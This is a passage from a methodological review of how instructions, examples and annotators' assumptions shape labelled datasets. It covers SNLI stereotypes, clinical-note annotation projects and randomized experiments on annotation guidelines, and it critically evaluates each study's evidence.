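Some patterns may come from the task itself, since "how long" is an obvious way to ask about duration. The researchers therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions from the instructions for two of the datasets, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. For Quoref, the name pattern appeared in 32% of questions with examples and 8% without. This was a small test, and if the same students wrote both sets, writing the first may have influenced the second. But the differences are large and show that the task explains only part of the repetition.

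Parmar and colleagues studied word patterns, not stereotypes, so we don't know whether examples containing stereotypes would spread in the same way. SNLI's instructions may have encouraged guessing more generally. One of their examples describes puppies chasing a stick, although the caption doesn't mention the dogs' age or purpose. Workers who followed this example with captions about people would have had to guess similar details about them.

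### Remedies for written text

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training data and the test data. This gives a more accurate estimate of how well a model handles text from new writers, but it doesn't remove stereotypes from the sentences. It also can't reveal a stereotype that both groups share, or a pattern that both copied from the same instructions.

Parmar and colleagues recommend more varied examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random sample of sentences that earlier workers wrote, but they did not test this. Adding more examples may not be enough. In five datasets, most of which had at least ten examples, workers used the dominant pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions. Samples of earlier work could also spread stereotypes from one worker to the next unless someone screens them first.

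Having other people relabel the text checks the labels but does not detect stereotypes in the sentences. Bowman and colleagues gave about 57,000 SNLI pairs to four more workers each, and the majority label matched the writer's in 91.2% of cases. Agreement was lowest for sentences that might be true (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.70 overall). These workers could only choose a label. The sentence about Muslims would pass, because "might be true" is the right label for a claim that the caption neither supports nor rules out.

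Reviewers would have to judge the wording separately. For photo captions, they could look at the photo and delete whatever it doesn't show. That rule would not work when workers are asked for sentences that might be true, because the task calls for unsupported details. Reviewers could still reject openly hostile sentences, but they would miss patterns that appear only in the totals. One sentence about women gossiping may be harmless, but hundreds of them are a problem if almost none are about men gossiping. To catch this, a project could randomly change the gender in its captions and compare what workers write for each version, preferably during a pilot, when it can still change the instructions.

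### Current use and text written by language models

Developers of large language models now rarely report results on these datasets (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024, *Lost in Inference*), although MNLI still received more than 600 citations in 2024. Researchers still train models on SNLI. *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) used it for both training and testing, *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) trained two older models on it, and *Beyond Tokens* (2026) used it to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3. These are research experiments, so they provide little evidence about whether SNLI's stereotypes reach the systems that most people use.

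*SEA-NLI* (2026) reports that new datasets increasingly contain text written by language models, often with human oversight. Proebsting and Poliak tested whether this avoids the problem by giving SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The models' sentences were more formulaic than the crowdworkers'. A classifier that saw only the written sentence, without the caption, should be right about a third of the time, but it reached 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the model-written versions. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a set with about 44,500 false sentences. Llama 2 took the word "catch" from the example about the puppies, and 95% of its sentences containing that word were ones that might be true.

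The models also made familiar gender associations. GPT-4 paired "woman" with "baking" and "dress", and "man" with "mowing" and "suit". Results for race were unclear, partly because the models mentioned it much less often than the crowdworkers had. Proebsting and Poliak compared lists of words by eye, so they can't say whether the models stereotyped more or less than the crowdworkers. All three models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones, which may write more varied sentences but could still make the same associations.

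## Evidence from clinical annotation projects

Assumptions can enter labelled medical records when a clinician chooses what to mention in a note and how to word it, and again when an annotator decides what that wording means. In a hypothetical case, a clinician who doubts a patient writes that she "claims" to be in pain, and an annotator then labels the pain as exaggerated. Nobody can tell from the label how much of it came from the clinician's doubt and how much from the annotator's reading of "claims".

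To separate annotators' assumptions from those the clinician wrote into the note, researchers would need something beyond the note, such as the clinician's account or a second version with the patient's gender changed. None of the annotation projects below had either, so none measured stereotyping by annotators. The projects on occupation, sentiment and severity of illness measured how often annotators disagreed. The projects on stigmatizing language used annotators' labels to measure how clinicians write. The only direct evidence about readers' assumptions comes from a Swedish experiment in which students read letters by patients.

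### Guessing a patient's sex from an illness story

*Is it possible to identify patient's sex when reading blinded illness narratives?* (Andersson, Salander and colleagues, 2008) used 81 letters in which people with cancer described how they had received their diagnosis. The researchers removed whatever revealed the writer's sex, for example by changing "husband" and "wife" to "co-habiter" and cutting references to prostate or gynaecological symptoms. Each of 130 medical and psychology students read about half of the letters quickly, guessed each writer's sex, and explained why.

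The students guessed correctly 61.7% of the time (65.2% for men's letters and 58.0% for women's). They chose "man" more often than "woman", which Andersson and colleagues suggest may come from treating men as the norm. But the accuracy figures imply that about 54% of the guesses were "man", only slightly more than the 52% of letters that men had written.

The explanations followed familiar stereotypes. Students expected men to write short, formal, factual letters and women to write long ones about feelings and relationships. Guesses based on these expectations beat chance overall but were badly wrong for some writers. One woman wrote only two sentences, about a cough, a cold and bleeding from the rectum, and 55 of 60 readers took her for a man. Women wrote all six letters that fewer than 30% of readers classified correctly.

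One letter divided its 67 readers almost equally over whether the writer was a man or a woman. Those who thought the writer was a woman described the letter as emotional and reflective, while those who thought the writer was a man described it as formal and focused on events, like an evaluation written on request. In another evenly divided case, some readers cited the patient's long wait to see a doctor as a sign of a man and others as a sign of a woman.

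Andersson and colleagues conclude that preconceptions about gender biased the students' interpretations. The conflicting explanations fit that conclusion, but a student who happened to notice the emotional passages may instead have guessed "woman" because of them. To rule this out, researchers would have to tell readers, at random, that the writer was a man or a woman. Andersson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment of this kind, in which readers of identical texts found a supposed male author more trustworthy and intelligent and a supposed female author more humane.

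Unlike these students, annotators of clinical notes rarely have to guess a patient's sex, because the note usually gives it, and they don't normally work from first impressions. The experiment shows that readers bring gendered expectations to stories of illness, but not how often those expectations would change a label for something other than sex, such as pain, mood or recovery.

### Paid work or housework

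An annotator might apply such expectations when a record describes what someone does all day. *Text mining occupations from the mental health electronic health record* (Chilman, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to develop software that could find patients' occupations in notes from mental health services in south London. A team of clinicians and researchers marked each occupation in the training documents and recorded whose it was, such as the patient's or a relative's. They practised on 600 documents to agree on guidelines, then labelled 1,000 more.

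Two annotators each labelled the same 200 of those documents. Cohen's kappa was 0.77 for job titles and 0.72 for whose job it was, within the range that conventionally allows tentative conclusions. Some disagreements came from vague wording. In one record, a woman "did several things, such as cleaning, cooking", and the annotators could not tell whether these were jobs or domestic tasks.

Stereotypes could easily lead an annotator to read cleaning and cooking as housework when the sentence begins with "she" and as paid work when it begins with "he". The project did not test this. Its kappa values measure only how much the annotators agreed overall, not whether they disagreed more about women's records than men's. If both annotators had assumed that a woman was describing housework, their labels would have counted as agreement.

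Many records did not make clear when a patient had held a job, so Chilman and colleagues spared annotators from guessing by not asking for dates in the guidelines. The researchers later introduced an assumption, however, because the software often mistook the job of a clinician named in the record for the patient's own. They programmed it never to assign a health or social care job to a patient. This rule prevents many errors, but the researchers acknowledge that it also means the software can never record that a patient works as a nurse.

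The form fields in the records gave an occupation for 14% of 341,720 patients, and adding the software's results raised this to 57%. An occupation was more likely to be available for men than for women. More of the men may have had paid jobs, or clinicians may have asked men about work more often. The annotators and the software may also have missed more of the women's jobs, for instance by treating cleaning as housework or by excluding nurses. The results can't show how much of this gap came from the clinicians and how much from the annotators.

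### What the writer believed and how the patient would feel

Sentiment labels for clinical notes involve even more guesswork, because they often describe the thoughts of someone the annotator has never met. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues (2026) asked five doctors to label 300 intensive-care notes from a Boston hospital. The doctors judged whether each note's writer believed that the patient was improving or would improve, was deteriorating, or was doing neither. They could also answer that the note didn't indicate the writer's opinion.

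Even with that option, agreement was very low. Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, and all five doctors chose the same label for only 32 notes. They agreed more on notes written shortly before a patient's death, perhaps because those notes were more explicit. Nagoor and colleagues list other possible causes of disagreement, including lapses of attention, unfamiliar writing styles and different medical backgrounds, but did not test them. They also did not ask the notes' writers what they had believed, so nobody knows which doctors were right.

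The researchers used the 32 notes that annotators labelled unanimously as their most reliable set, and the 110 notes with at least four matching votes as a second set. Selecting notes by agreement removes the ones that were hardest to interpret, so the models' accuracy of up to 82% on the unanimously labelled notes is a poor guide to their accuracy on ordinary notes.

The doctors also highlighted the passages that had influenced them. Even on the notes they all labelled the same way, different doctors' highlights had little wording in common, with an average overlap of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't make the labels wrong, since a long note can contain several good reasons for the same conclusion, but five matching labels don't show that the doctors relied on the same evidence.

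*Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* (Morsy, Peters and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on a question that is no easier to verify. Two annotators, one with clinical expertise and one without, labelled 165 notes about patients with mental health conditions as positive, neutral or negative from the patient's perspective. They first judged the emotional effect of the tone and language alone, then labelled the notes again, taking the medical facts into account as well. Kappa was 0.71 in the first round and 0.76 in the second.

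Morsy and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are third-party stand-ins for the reactions of patients, whom they could not ask because the records were anonymous. The annotators had also gone through several rounds of calibration, which can teach people to make the same guess as well as to read more carefully. Their agreement shows that two people could apply a shared idea of how patients feel. Li and colleagues' study of social media posts gives reason to doubt that such an idea is accurate, because annotators in that study missed most of the emotions that writers reported.

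*Assessing Physician and Patient Agreement* (Floyd, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) included patients as annotators, though not the patients described in the notes. The researchers used 100 notes about people recovering from a broken upper arm near the shoulder. Orthopaedic residents had already sorted the notes into treatment success, improvement, deterioration and treatment failure, with a senior surgeon settling disputes. Two women who had been orthopaedic patients then sorted the same notes, and a programme manager settled their disputes. For the comparison, the researchers counted improvement, deterioration and treatment failure all as failure.

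Physicians and patients agreed on 78 notes, with a kappa of 0.32. Of the 25 notes that physicians labelled as successes, patients labelled 14 as failures, and they labelled as successes 8 notes that physicians had labelled as failures. This is weak evidence that patients set a higher standard, because if neither group were stricter, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

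The two patients also differed from each other. One labelled 19 notes as successes and the other 35, so the first was stricter than the physicians and the second more lenient. Their kappa was 0.41, compared with 0.49 among the physicians on a larger set of 1,000 notes. Two patients are too few to distinguish a difference between patients and physicians from a difference between individuals.

Floyd and colleagues measured disagreement about what success means, not stereotyping, but they also compared the disputed notes with the rest. Physicians and patients disagreed on 20 of the 82 notes about women (24%) and 2 of the 18 about men (11%). The difference was not significant (p = 0.22), though with so few men the study could have missed a real one. Other clinical projects that know each patient's sex could easily make the same check. A difference would show where to look for stereotyping but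 would not prove it.

### Labelling stigmatizing language

Some projects study note writers' bias directly by asking annotators to find wording that might stigmatize a patient. Four of them show how much the task depends on its definition: Harrigian, Zirikly and colleagues (2023), *Characterization of Stigmatizing Language in Medical Records*; Scroggins, Hulchafo and colleagues (2024), *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*; Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*; and Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*.

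| Project | What annotators looked for | Annotators | Checks on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrigian and colleagues | Doubt about the patient's account or portrayal as obstinate; failure to follow medical advice; judgements of behaviour | Physicians and a research assistant | At least two annotators for most excerpts |
| Scroggins and colleagues | Marginalized identities; "difficult" patients; power or privilege; clinicians' authority over patients; doubt about credibility | Four people with expertise in nursing or qualitative research | Two annotators per note; discussion of disagreements, with the whole team if necessary |
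| Landi and colleagues | Negative judgement, bias or devaluation; separately, "privileging" language | Three clinicians | All three labelled the same 100 of 1,290 excerpts |
| Xue and colleagues | Harrigian and colleagues' three categories, plus misgendering | Two of the researchers | Practice rounds until kappa exceeded 0.80; both labelled about 10% of the notes |

These definitions require annotators to judge the clinician's attitude as well as the words. The definition used by Scroggins and colleagues, for example, includes social details that the clinician seems to have considered undesirable. One of their examples describes a patient as a "Dominican unmarried unemployed female". Every word may be true, so any stigma lies in the decision to mention these facts. A social worker arranging support might need to know that a patient has no job, and an annotator who sees only the note has to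 guess why the writer included it.

Harrigian and colleagues discuss the difficulty of identifying stigmatizing language in clinical notes. Clinicians have a duty to record things like drug use, whereas insults on social media are usually better left unsaid. A small change of phrasing can decide whether the record stigmatizes the patient. Their annotators saw each suspect term with up to ten words on either side. This short excerpt omits much of what might trigger an annotator's stereotypes about the patient, although it keeps pronouns. It can also omit the medical reason for a remark.

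Landi and colleagues gave their clinicians no clear option for labelling a plain factual statement about the patient. Their instructions said to choose "neutral" if a term referred to someone other than the patient or to no one in particular, or was part of standard text, and "privileging" if it described the patient positively, even without any favouritism. An annotator who reads that a patient was compliant with her medication, and thinks this is simply true, has to choose "privileging" or stretch the definition of "neutral".

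The three annotators still agreed closely, with a Gwet's AC2 of 0.86 on the 100 excerpts they all labelled. AC2 corrects for chance agreement and is less affected than kappa when one label dominates. Clear rules can produce such agreement even when the concept behind them is disputed. In an earlier step, four people with medical or nursing backgrounds had rated a list of 62 terms with invented examples. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a term was stigmatizing but only 48% on whether it was privileging. Landi and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed definition of biased language in medical records.

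Annotators' backgrounds may also affect the labels. All four projects used clinicians and researchers as annotators. Scroggins and colleagues list "patient complaining of lightheadedness" as an example of language that portrays a patient as difficult, but many clinicians routinely use "complaining of" for any symptom. Annotators with the same training as the note writers may overlook wording that patients would resent, and those without it may read a standard phrase as hostile. None of the projects compared clinicians' labels with patients'.

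### Notes about gender-expansive patients

Xue and colleagues used their labels to compare 366 hospital notes about gender-expansive patients with 388 notes about other patients. Gender-expansive people are those whose gender identity or expression goes beyond the conventional categories of male and female. To find the 366 notes, the researchers searched for terms such as "transgender" and "nonbinary" and confirmed by hand that the terms described the patient.

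Annotators found stigmatizing language in 62.3% of the notes about gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the notes about other patients. Much of the gap came from misgendering, or referring to a patient with pronouns, names or descriptions that don't match their gender identity. Without misgendering, the rate for gender-expansive patients was 41.8%. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds of stigmatizing language were still about twice as high in their notes.

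The definition of misgendering left annotators little room for assumptions. They could apply the label only if the note itself established the patient's gender identity and the clinician then contradicted it, so they could not infer the patient's pronouns from a name or medical history. They did not count medically necessary references to anatomy as misgendering, and they left the label off if the note gave too little information.

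The remaining gap may reflect the clinicians' attitudes, but the annotators could see which patients were gender-expansive and may have expected more stigma in those patients' notes. If both annotators had that expectation, they could still have reached the reported kappa of 0.85, because kappa measures only how well they agree with each other. The researchers could test this by hiding references to gender identity while annotators label the other categories.

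The gap might also partly come from differences in the patients' conditions, because the analysis did not adjust for diagnosis. The project counts "Pt agitated" as a stigmatizing description, but it can be an accurate clinical observation, and one group may have included more patients who came to the hospital in a mental health crisis. Xue and colleagues also warn that their search favours notes in which clinicians discussed gender identity openly, which may not be typical of gender-expansive patients' records.

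Their notes came from the Boston hospital that also supplied the notes labelled by Nagoor and colleagues and by Morsy and colleagues, and some of those used by Harrigian and colleagues and by Landi and colleagues. That hospital's writing habits therefore strongly influence this research. When Landi and colleagues trained a model on obstetric notes from New York and tested it on the Boston notes, its F1 score fell from 0.96 to below 0.70. A word that is a routine clinical term in one specialty can be a criticism in another.

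### Eleven experts and eleven models

Experts can disagree widely even when no stereotype about a social group is likely to be involved. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) studied how such disagreement affects models trained on experts' labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital had rated the same 60 cases from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable). Each case consisted of only six numbers: the doses of two drugs, heart rate, blood pressure and two measures related to oxygen. The consultants had no written notes to interpret and no information about the patient's gender or background.

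Eleven consultants rated the same intensive-care cases, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.38. Researchers then trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and applied all 11 models to 2,600 cases from another intensive-care database. The models' ratings had an average pairwise kappa of 0.26, with individual pairs ranging from slightly below zero to 0.48. A hospital using one of these models would therefore get noticeably different ratings depending on which consultant had supplied the labels.

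The researchers also measured how well each model could reproduce the ratings of the consultant it had learned from, which they call learnability. A low score may mean that a consultant applied rules inconsistently, or that the rules were too complex to learn from 60 cases. Consultants with high scores can still disagree with one another. Two of the most learnable consultants used the scale very differently. One gave the middle rating, C, to 3.3% of cases and the worst, E, to 10%, while the other gave C to 36.7% and E to 1.7%. Their models agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27.

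Sylolypavan and colleagues then tested two ways of forming a consensus. They trained one model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants and another on the majority vote of only those whose labels were most learnable. Of the 2,600 test cases, half were patients who left intensive care alive within the hour, for whom the researchers counted A as correct, and half were patients who died within the hour, for whom they counted E as correct. The model trained on all the consultants' votes had an F1 score of 0.254, and the model trained on the selected consultants' votes scored 0.438.

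The researchers conclude that projects should check learnability before combining experts' labels, but their test only weakly supports this. The type of F1 they used equals the share of correct answers, so a model that always answered A would have scored 0.5 and beaten both. The consultants had also rated how ill patients were, not whether they would leave or die within an hour, and any model that favoured the middle ratings was bound to do badly. The three consultants the researchers call highly learnable include the two whose models recognised the most patients about to leave alive, so the selected group may have done better simply because it used A more often. Its advantage was small in a version of the test with five hours of data per patient and more forgiving cut-offs.

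Selecting experts by learnability would also not reduce stereotyping. A model can perfectly learn the rule used by an annotator who labels every nurse as female, while an annotator who weighs the evidence in each sentence may be harder to imitate. Other studies are better tests of the general case for and against consensus, but this one shows that models trained on different experts' labels can differ greatly.

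### A rule against inferences beyond the note

Guidelines can also limit assumptions by telling annotators not to make them. Holderness, Atwood and colleagues (2023) did this in *Annotation of Trauma-related Linguistic Features in Psychiatric Electronic Health Records*. Three clinical experts marked traumatic events, perpetrators, symptoms and substance problems in 101 notes about patients with both post-traumatic stress disorder and a psychotic disorder. The guidelines told them to take a neutral stance and not to infer diagnoses or make assumptions "not plainly made by the text itself".

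The annotation guidelines mattered most when a patient who might have been delusional reported abuse, because annotators found it hard to decide whether to believe such reports. They labelled an event "factual" by default and chose "maybe" or "unlikely" only if the sentence clearly expressed doubt. In one document, they therefore labelled "possible sexual assault" as "maybe", but labelled a later statement that the patient "noted that she had been assaulted" as "factual". For drugs and alcohol, annotators ignored unspecified use and positive test results unless the clinician's wording indicated abuse or dependence.

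The default label, "factual", keeps annotators from dismissing a report because they believe people with psychosis are unreliable. But the label goes beyond the note, which states only that the patient reported an assault. A label such as "reported by the patient" would follow the rule more closely.

The rule also addresses only the bias that annotators add. If a clinician writes "possible" because of an unfounded doubt about the patient, a careful annotator will copy that doubt into the label. A dataset can therefore match its notes exactly and still contain the clinicians' prejudices. Researchers who want to know what happened to patients would need other evidence, such as interviews or records from outside the hospital.

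Holderness and colleagues also removed a question that invited speculation. An early version of their guidelines asked annotators to link symptoms to the traumatic events behind them, but the connection was usually unclear except for symptoms such as flashbacks and nightmares. Removing such a question may be more reliable than asking annotators to answer it without making assumptions.

The researchers did not test whether the rule changed any labels. Two annotators independently labelled 23 notes, and their agreement, measured by average F1 score, was 0.69 for the marked passages, 0.59 for the links between them and 0.87 for attributes such as the type of event. The researchers have no comparable figures for annotators working without the rule. They collected these labels at several points while still revising the guidelines. Software had marked the obvious terms beforehand, which probably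 raised agreement.

Controlled tests of guidelines on other kinds of text can give some idea of what such a rule might achieve, but a direct test would be simple to design. Researchers would randomly split annotators into two groups and have both label the same notes, one group with the rule and one without it. Some notes would come in two versions that differ only in the patient's gender. The researchers would count labels that the text doesn't support, and check whether the rule reduced the difference in labels between the two versions without making annotators miss events that the notes clearly describe.

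## Experiments on guidelines and definitions

A project can try to counter annotators' assumptions with little effort by rewriting its guidelines before labelling begins. Several research teams have tested this by giving comparable annotators different instructions for the same texts. Most of these experiments assigned the instructions at random, so differences in the labels can be attributed to the instructions. Some teams measured agreement between annotators and others measured differences between groups of annotators, but hardly any checked for stereotyped labels.

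### Personal judgement or a single rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, and disagreement is information about what people believe. This suits a researcher studying what people find hateful. In prescriptive annotation, which a company needs to enforce its content policy, annotators all apply one belief set out in the guidelines. Disagreement is then a sign that someone misapplied the guidelines or that they are unclear. Röttger and colleagues argue that most projects choose neither approach, so their labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a rule.

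The choice also determines whether an assumption counts as an error. "A woman" is a valid answer if a project asks annotators whom they picture when they read about a nurse, but it is wrong if the project asks what the sentence establishes about the nurse's gender.

To illustrate the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom into three groups, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not hateful.

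| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling about the post | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed criteria for hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Only the detailed criteria raised agreement. The short definition, which covered abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, did no better than asking annotators for their personal feelings. Part of the gain may come from an instruction to disregard personal feelings, which appears in the printed prompt for the detailed criteria but not in the one for the short definition. The researchers had also chosen tweets on which earlier annotators disagreed, which left more room for improvement than an ordinary collection would.

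The high kappa does not show that the criteria were good, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that implicit biases may persist even under explicit guidance. They see one clear advantage in a written rule, since outsiders can read and object to it. They do not compare men's labels with women's, so the experiment provides no evidence about differences between groups.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) found in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* that showing annotators a short definition did not consistently raise their agreement. They asked 56 people whether each of 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was. Twenty-five participants, chosen at random, saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was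 between 0.18 and 0.29 for all questions in both groups.

Participants who saw the definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who did not (p = 0.01). The share labelled as hate speech did not differ significantly (32.6% with the definition, 40.3% without). Ross and colleagues conclude that people partly adjusted their own opinions to fit the definition. A simpler explanation is that the definition came from Twitter's rules and was worded as a prohibition, so anyone who decided that a tweet matched it had practically decided that Twitter should remove it. Participants with the definition gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions only 3.6% of the time.

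### Rules that annotators don't follow

Detailed guidelines do not always raise agreement. In *Disambiguating sentiment annotation*, Äyräväinen, Hinds and Davidson (2025) randomly gave 106 crowdworkers, 53 in each group, either minimal or detailed instructions for labelling 252 sentences as positive, negative, mixed or neutral. Other crowdworkers had written each sentence to fit an intended label, and native English speakers had checked the sentences. The minimal instructions named the four labels and gave two examples. The detailed instructions defined sentiment, gave three examples of each label, and set out rules for nine kinds of ambiguous sentence. Under one rule, if a sentence expresses opposing feelings about two things and one feeling is clearly stronger, that feeling decides the label, so praise for excellent food outweighs a complaint about slow service.

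The researchers had predicted that detailed instructions would raise agreement, but alpha was significantly lower with detailed instructions (0.50) than with minimal ones (0.59). When participants relabelled 72 of the sentences a week later, those with detailed instructions repeated their own labels slightly less often (76.8% against 80.2%), though this difference was not significant.

Yet the majority vote matched the intended label more often with detailed instructions:

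| Type of sentence | Example | Minimal instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on perspective | "England lost to France." | 75% | 93% |
| Sarcasm | "I love being criticised first thing in the morning!" | 86% | 100% |
| Two opinion holders | "I liked it, but my girlfriend disliked it." | 50% | 68% |
| Two targets | "I liked the food, but the waiter was rude." | 50% | 64% |
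| Rhetorical question | "Why must we argue all the time?" | 96% | 89% |
| All nine types | | 79% | 86% |

Sentences with two opinion holders or two targets explain much of the contradiction. Many express one positive and one negative feeling of unequal strength, and the detailed instructions tell annotators to label the stronger one. Over 90% of the participants with minimal instructions labelled such sentences "mixed", a shortcut that gave them high agreement. With detailed instructions, about 40% followed the rule and about 50% still chose "mixed". The detailed instructions therefore produced more of the intended labels but less agreement, so a project that judged its guidelines by alpha alone would have rejected the better version.

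"Better" here means closer to the researchers' own rules, which only one group had seen. Someone can understand a sentence about good food and very rude service correctly and still label it "mixed". The higher score shows that detailed instructions partly succeeded in getting people to apply the researchers' convention.

Inattention doesn't fully explain why so many people ignored the rule, because even among the 28 participants who matched the intended labels best, about half still chose "mixed". In a questionnaire, 36% of the group with detailed instructions agreed that the instructions went against their intuition. One participant remembered an example that treated a football victory as positive, but labelled similar sentences neutral because they stated facts about teams the participant didn't care about. Äyräväinen and colleagues also suspect that the length of the instructions overloaded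 some people.

The researchers suggest that detailed instructions may help with perspective-dependent sentences and rhetorical questions. The evidence is thin, because agreement (alpha) was only 0.02 higher than with minimal instructions for both types, and the researchers did not test differences by sentence type. The evidence is stronger for perspective-dependent sentences, where the majority vote also improved, from 21 to 26 of the 28 sentences. For rhetorical questions, it got slightly worse. Detailed instructions look at least as promising for sarcasm, where the majority vote improved and agreement did not fall.

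The difference from the hate speech results probably comes from what annotators believed beforehand. Röttger and colleagues' annotators started with different ideas of what counts as hateful, and the criteria gave them a shared definition. Only some of Äyräväinen and colleagues' annotators stopped using a shortcut they already shared when they were given rules. A rule against inferring gender from a job title might lower agreement in the same way if most annotators already make that inference.

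### The concept and the amount of detail

Longer guidelines usually ask for different things than shorter ones, as well as explaining them more fully. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) separated these differences in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. Each of 354 participants in the United States read six of 300 news articles and rated, from 1 to 6, how far they agreed that each article contained linguistic, gender, political and context bias. Context bias is slant from what an article leaves out, adds or gives unequal space.

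For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote three definitions, each describing a different concept. Gender bias, for instance, could mean that people of one gender appear more prominently or more often as experts, that the article relies on gender stereotypes, or that it dwells on someone's looks or family for no good reason. Each definition had a short version with one example and a long version with further explanation and three examples. Each participant saw only one definition of each kind of bias, chosen at random.

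The concept significantly affected ratings for all four kinds of bias. The effect was largest for linguistic bias, where people looking for loaded words gave ratings about 0.8 points higher than people looking for demeaning labels. The largest gap between concepts was about 0.3 points for gender bias and about 0.2 for political and context bias. Length significantly affected ratings only for linguistic bias, where the long versions raised them by 0.26 points.

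These shifts do not mean that anyone misjudged the articles. A report can quote only male experts without describing anyone in a stereotyped way, and the researchers deliberately chose concepts that can vary independently. Two datasets with labels for "gender bias" may therefore record different things. The result for length does not show that rules about borderline cases or exclusions are useless, because the long versions contained no such rules and only repeated the same idea with more examples.

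Participants often disagreed even when they had the same definition. The researchers had several people rate a subset of the articles under identical definitions, and calculated alpha for each kind of bias:

| Kind of bias | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 0.56 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Context | 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.28 |
| Linguistic | 0.17 | 0.06 to 0.27 |
| Gender | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

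Participants may have agreed about gender bias no more than they would by chance. Alpha may overstate their disagreement, because it tends to be low when items differ little, and participants saw little gender bias in most articles (the average rating was 2.12). Even so, one person's rating would be a poor guide to whether a particular article is biased.

The example in the stereotype-based definition also shows why stereotypes are hard to label. It contrasts a man's "firm, strategic response" with a woman who "responded emotionally". An annotator can't tell whether this is a stereotype or an accurate report without knowing how the two people behaved, and an annotator who expects women to be emotional may not question the description. Wessel and colleagues measured how people rate stereotypes in news articles, but not whether the raters applied stereotypes of their own.

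Four language models rated all 300 articles under all 24 definitions. The figures below are the largest differences between the average ratings for any two concepts:

| | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
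| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The models were more sensitive to the concept than people in every case except Llama's ratings for gender bias, because Llama found almost no gender bias under any definition. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task whichever definition they receive, while models follow the wording more literally. Following the wording literally would help a project that wants annotators to apply a narrow concept, but hinder one that wants the everyday sense of the word.

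The models' stated confidence hardly varied, so it could not identify ratings that a different definition would have changed. GPT-4o's and Claude's ratings correlated at 0.73 to 0.82, while correlations between models and people were only 0.26 to 0.51. The lower correlations are partly due to noise in the human ratings, since most combinations of article and definition had only one human rater. All four models are weaker than the best current ones, and two are very small, so the effects may differ in size in the best current models.

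### Asking about facts or about rule violations

Some projects ask annotators only whether a text has certain features, then use a rule to turn the answers into labels. For example, a platform might ask whether a comment contains obscene language and count every "yes" as a violation. This might keep annotators' opinions of the writer out of the labels. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives the same result as asking annotators directly whether there is a violation.

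The researchers invented rules for four settings: comments in an online forum, clothes at an office or school, school meals, and dogs in an apartment building. Each set of rules prohibited three features. Each setting had 2,000 items, which were texts for the forum and photos for the rest. Some participants judged whether each feature was present, without seeing the rules, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any of the three. Others read the rules and decided whether the item broke them. Each item was judged by 20 people in each condition.

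The factual questions produced more violations in every setting. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for comments and clothes, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Labels differed significantly for 3.5% of individual comments and 37.8% of individual meals. When the researchers told the factual group what the features were for (in the forum, deciding whether a comment was respectful), the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10%, so lack of context does not explain the gap. Neither does the order of the questions, or whether the researchers asked about breaking the rules or complying with them.

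Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to a verdict. Carelessness could also contribute, because the factual condition gave participants three chances to make a mistake. If people wrongly reported an absent feature 5% of the time, independently for each feature, about 14% of harmless items (1 − 0.95³) would count as violations, compared with 5% for a single question with the same error rate. The researchers found higher rates in the factual condition for 11 of the 12 individual features, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But participants in the other condition chose features to justify their verdict, so those who saw no violation had little reason to choose any.

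The difference carried over to models, as classifiers trained on the factual labels flagged too many items compared with people's direct judgements. In a preliminary analysis of the forum comments, switching from direct to factual labels changed the predicted violation rate by 13.5% for comments that mention men and 14.6% for those that mention women. This is the study's only comparison between social groups, and the gap is small and reported without a significance test.

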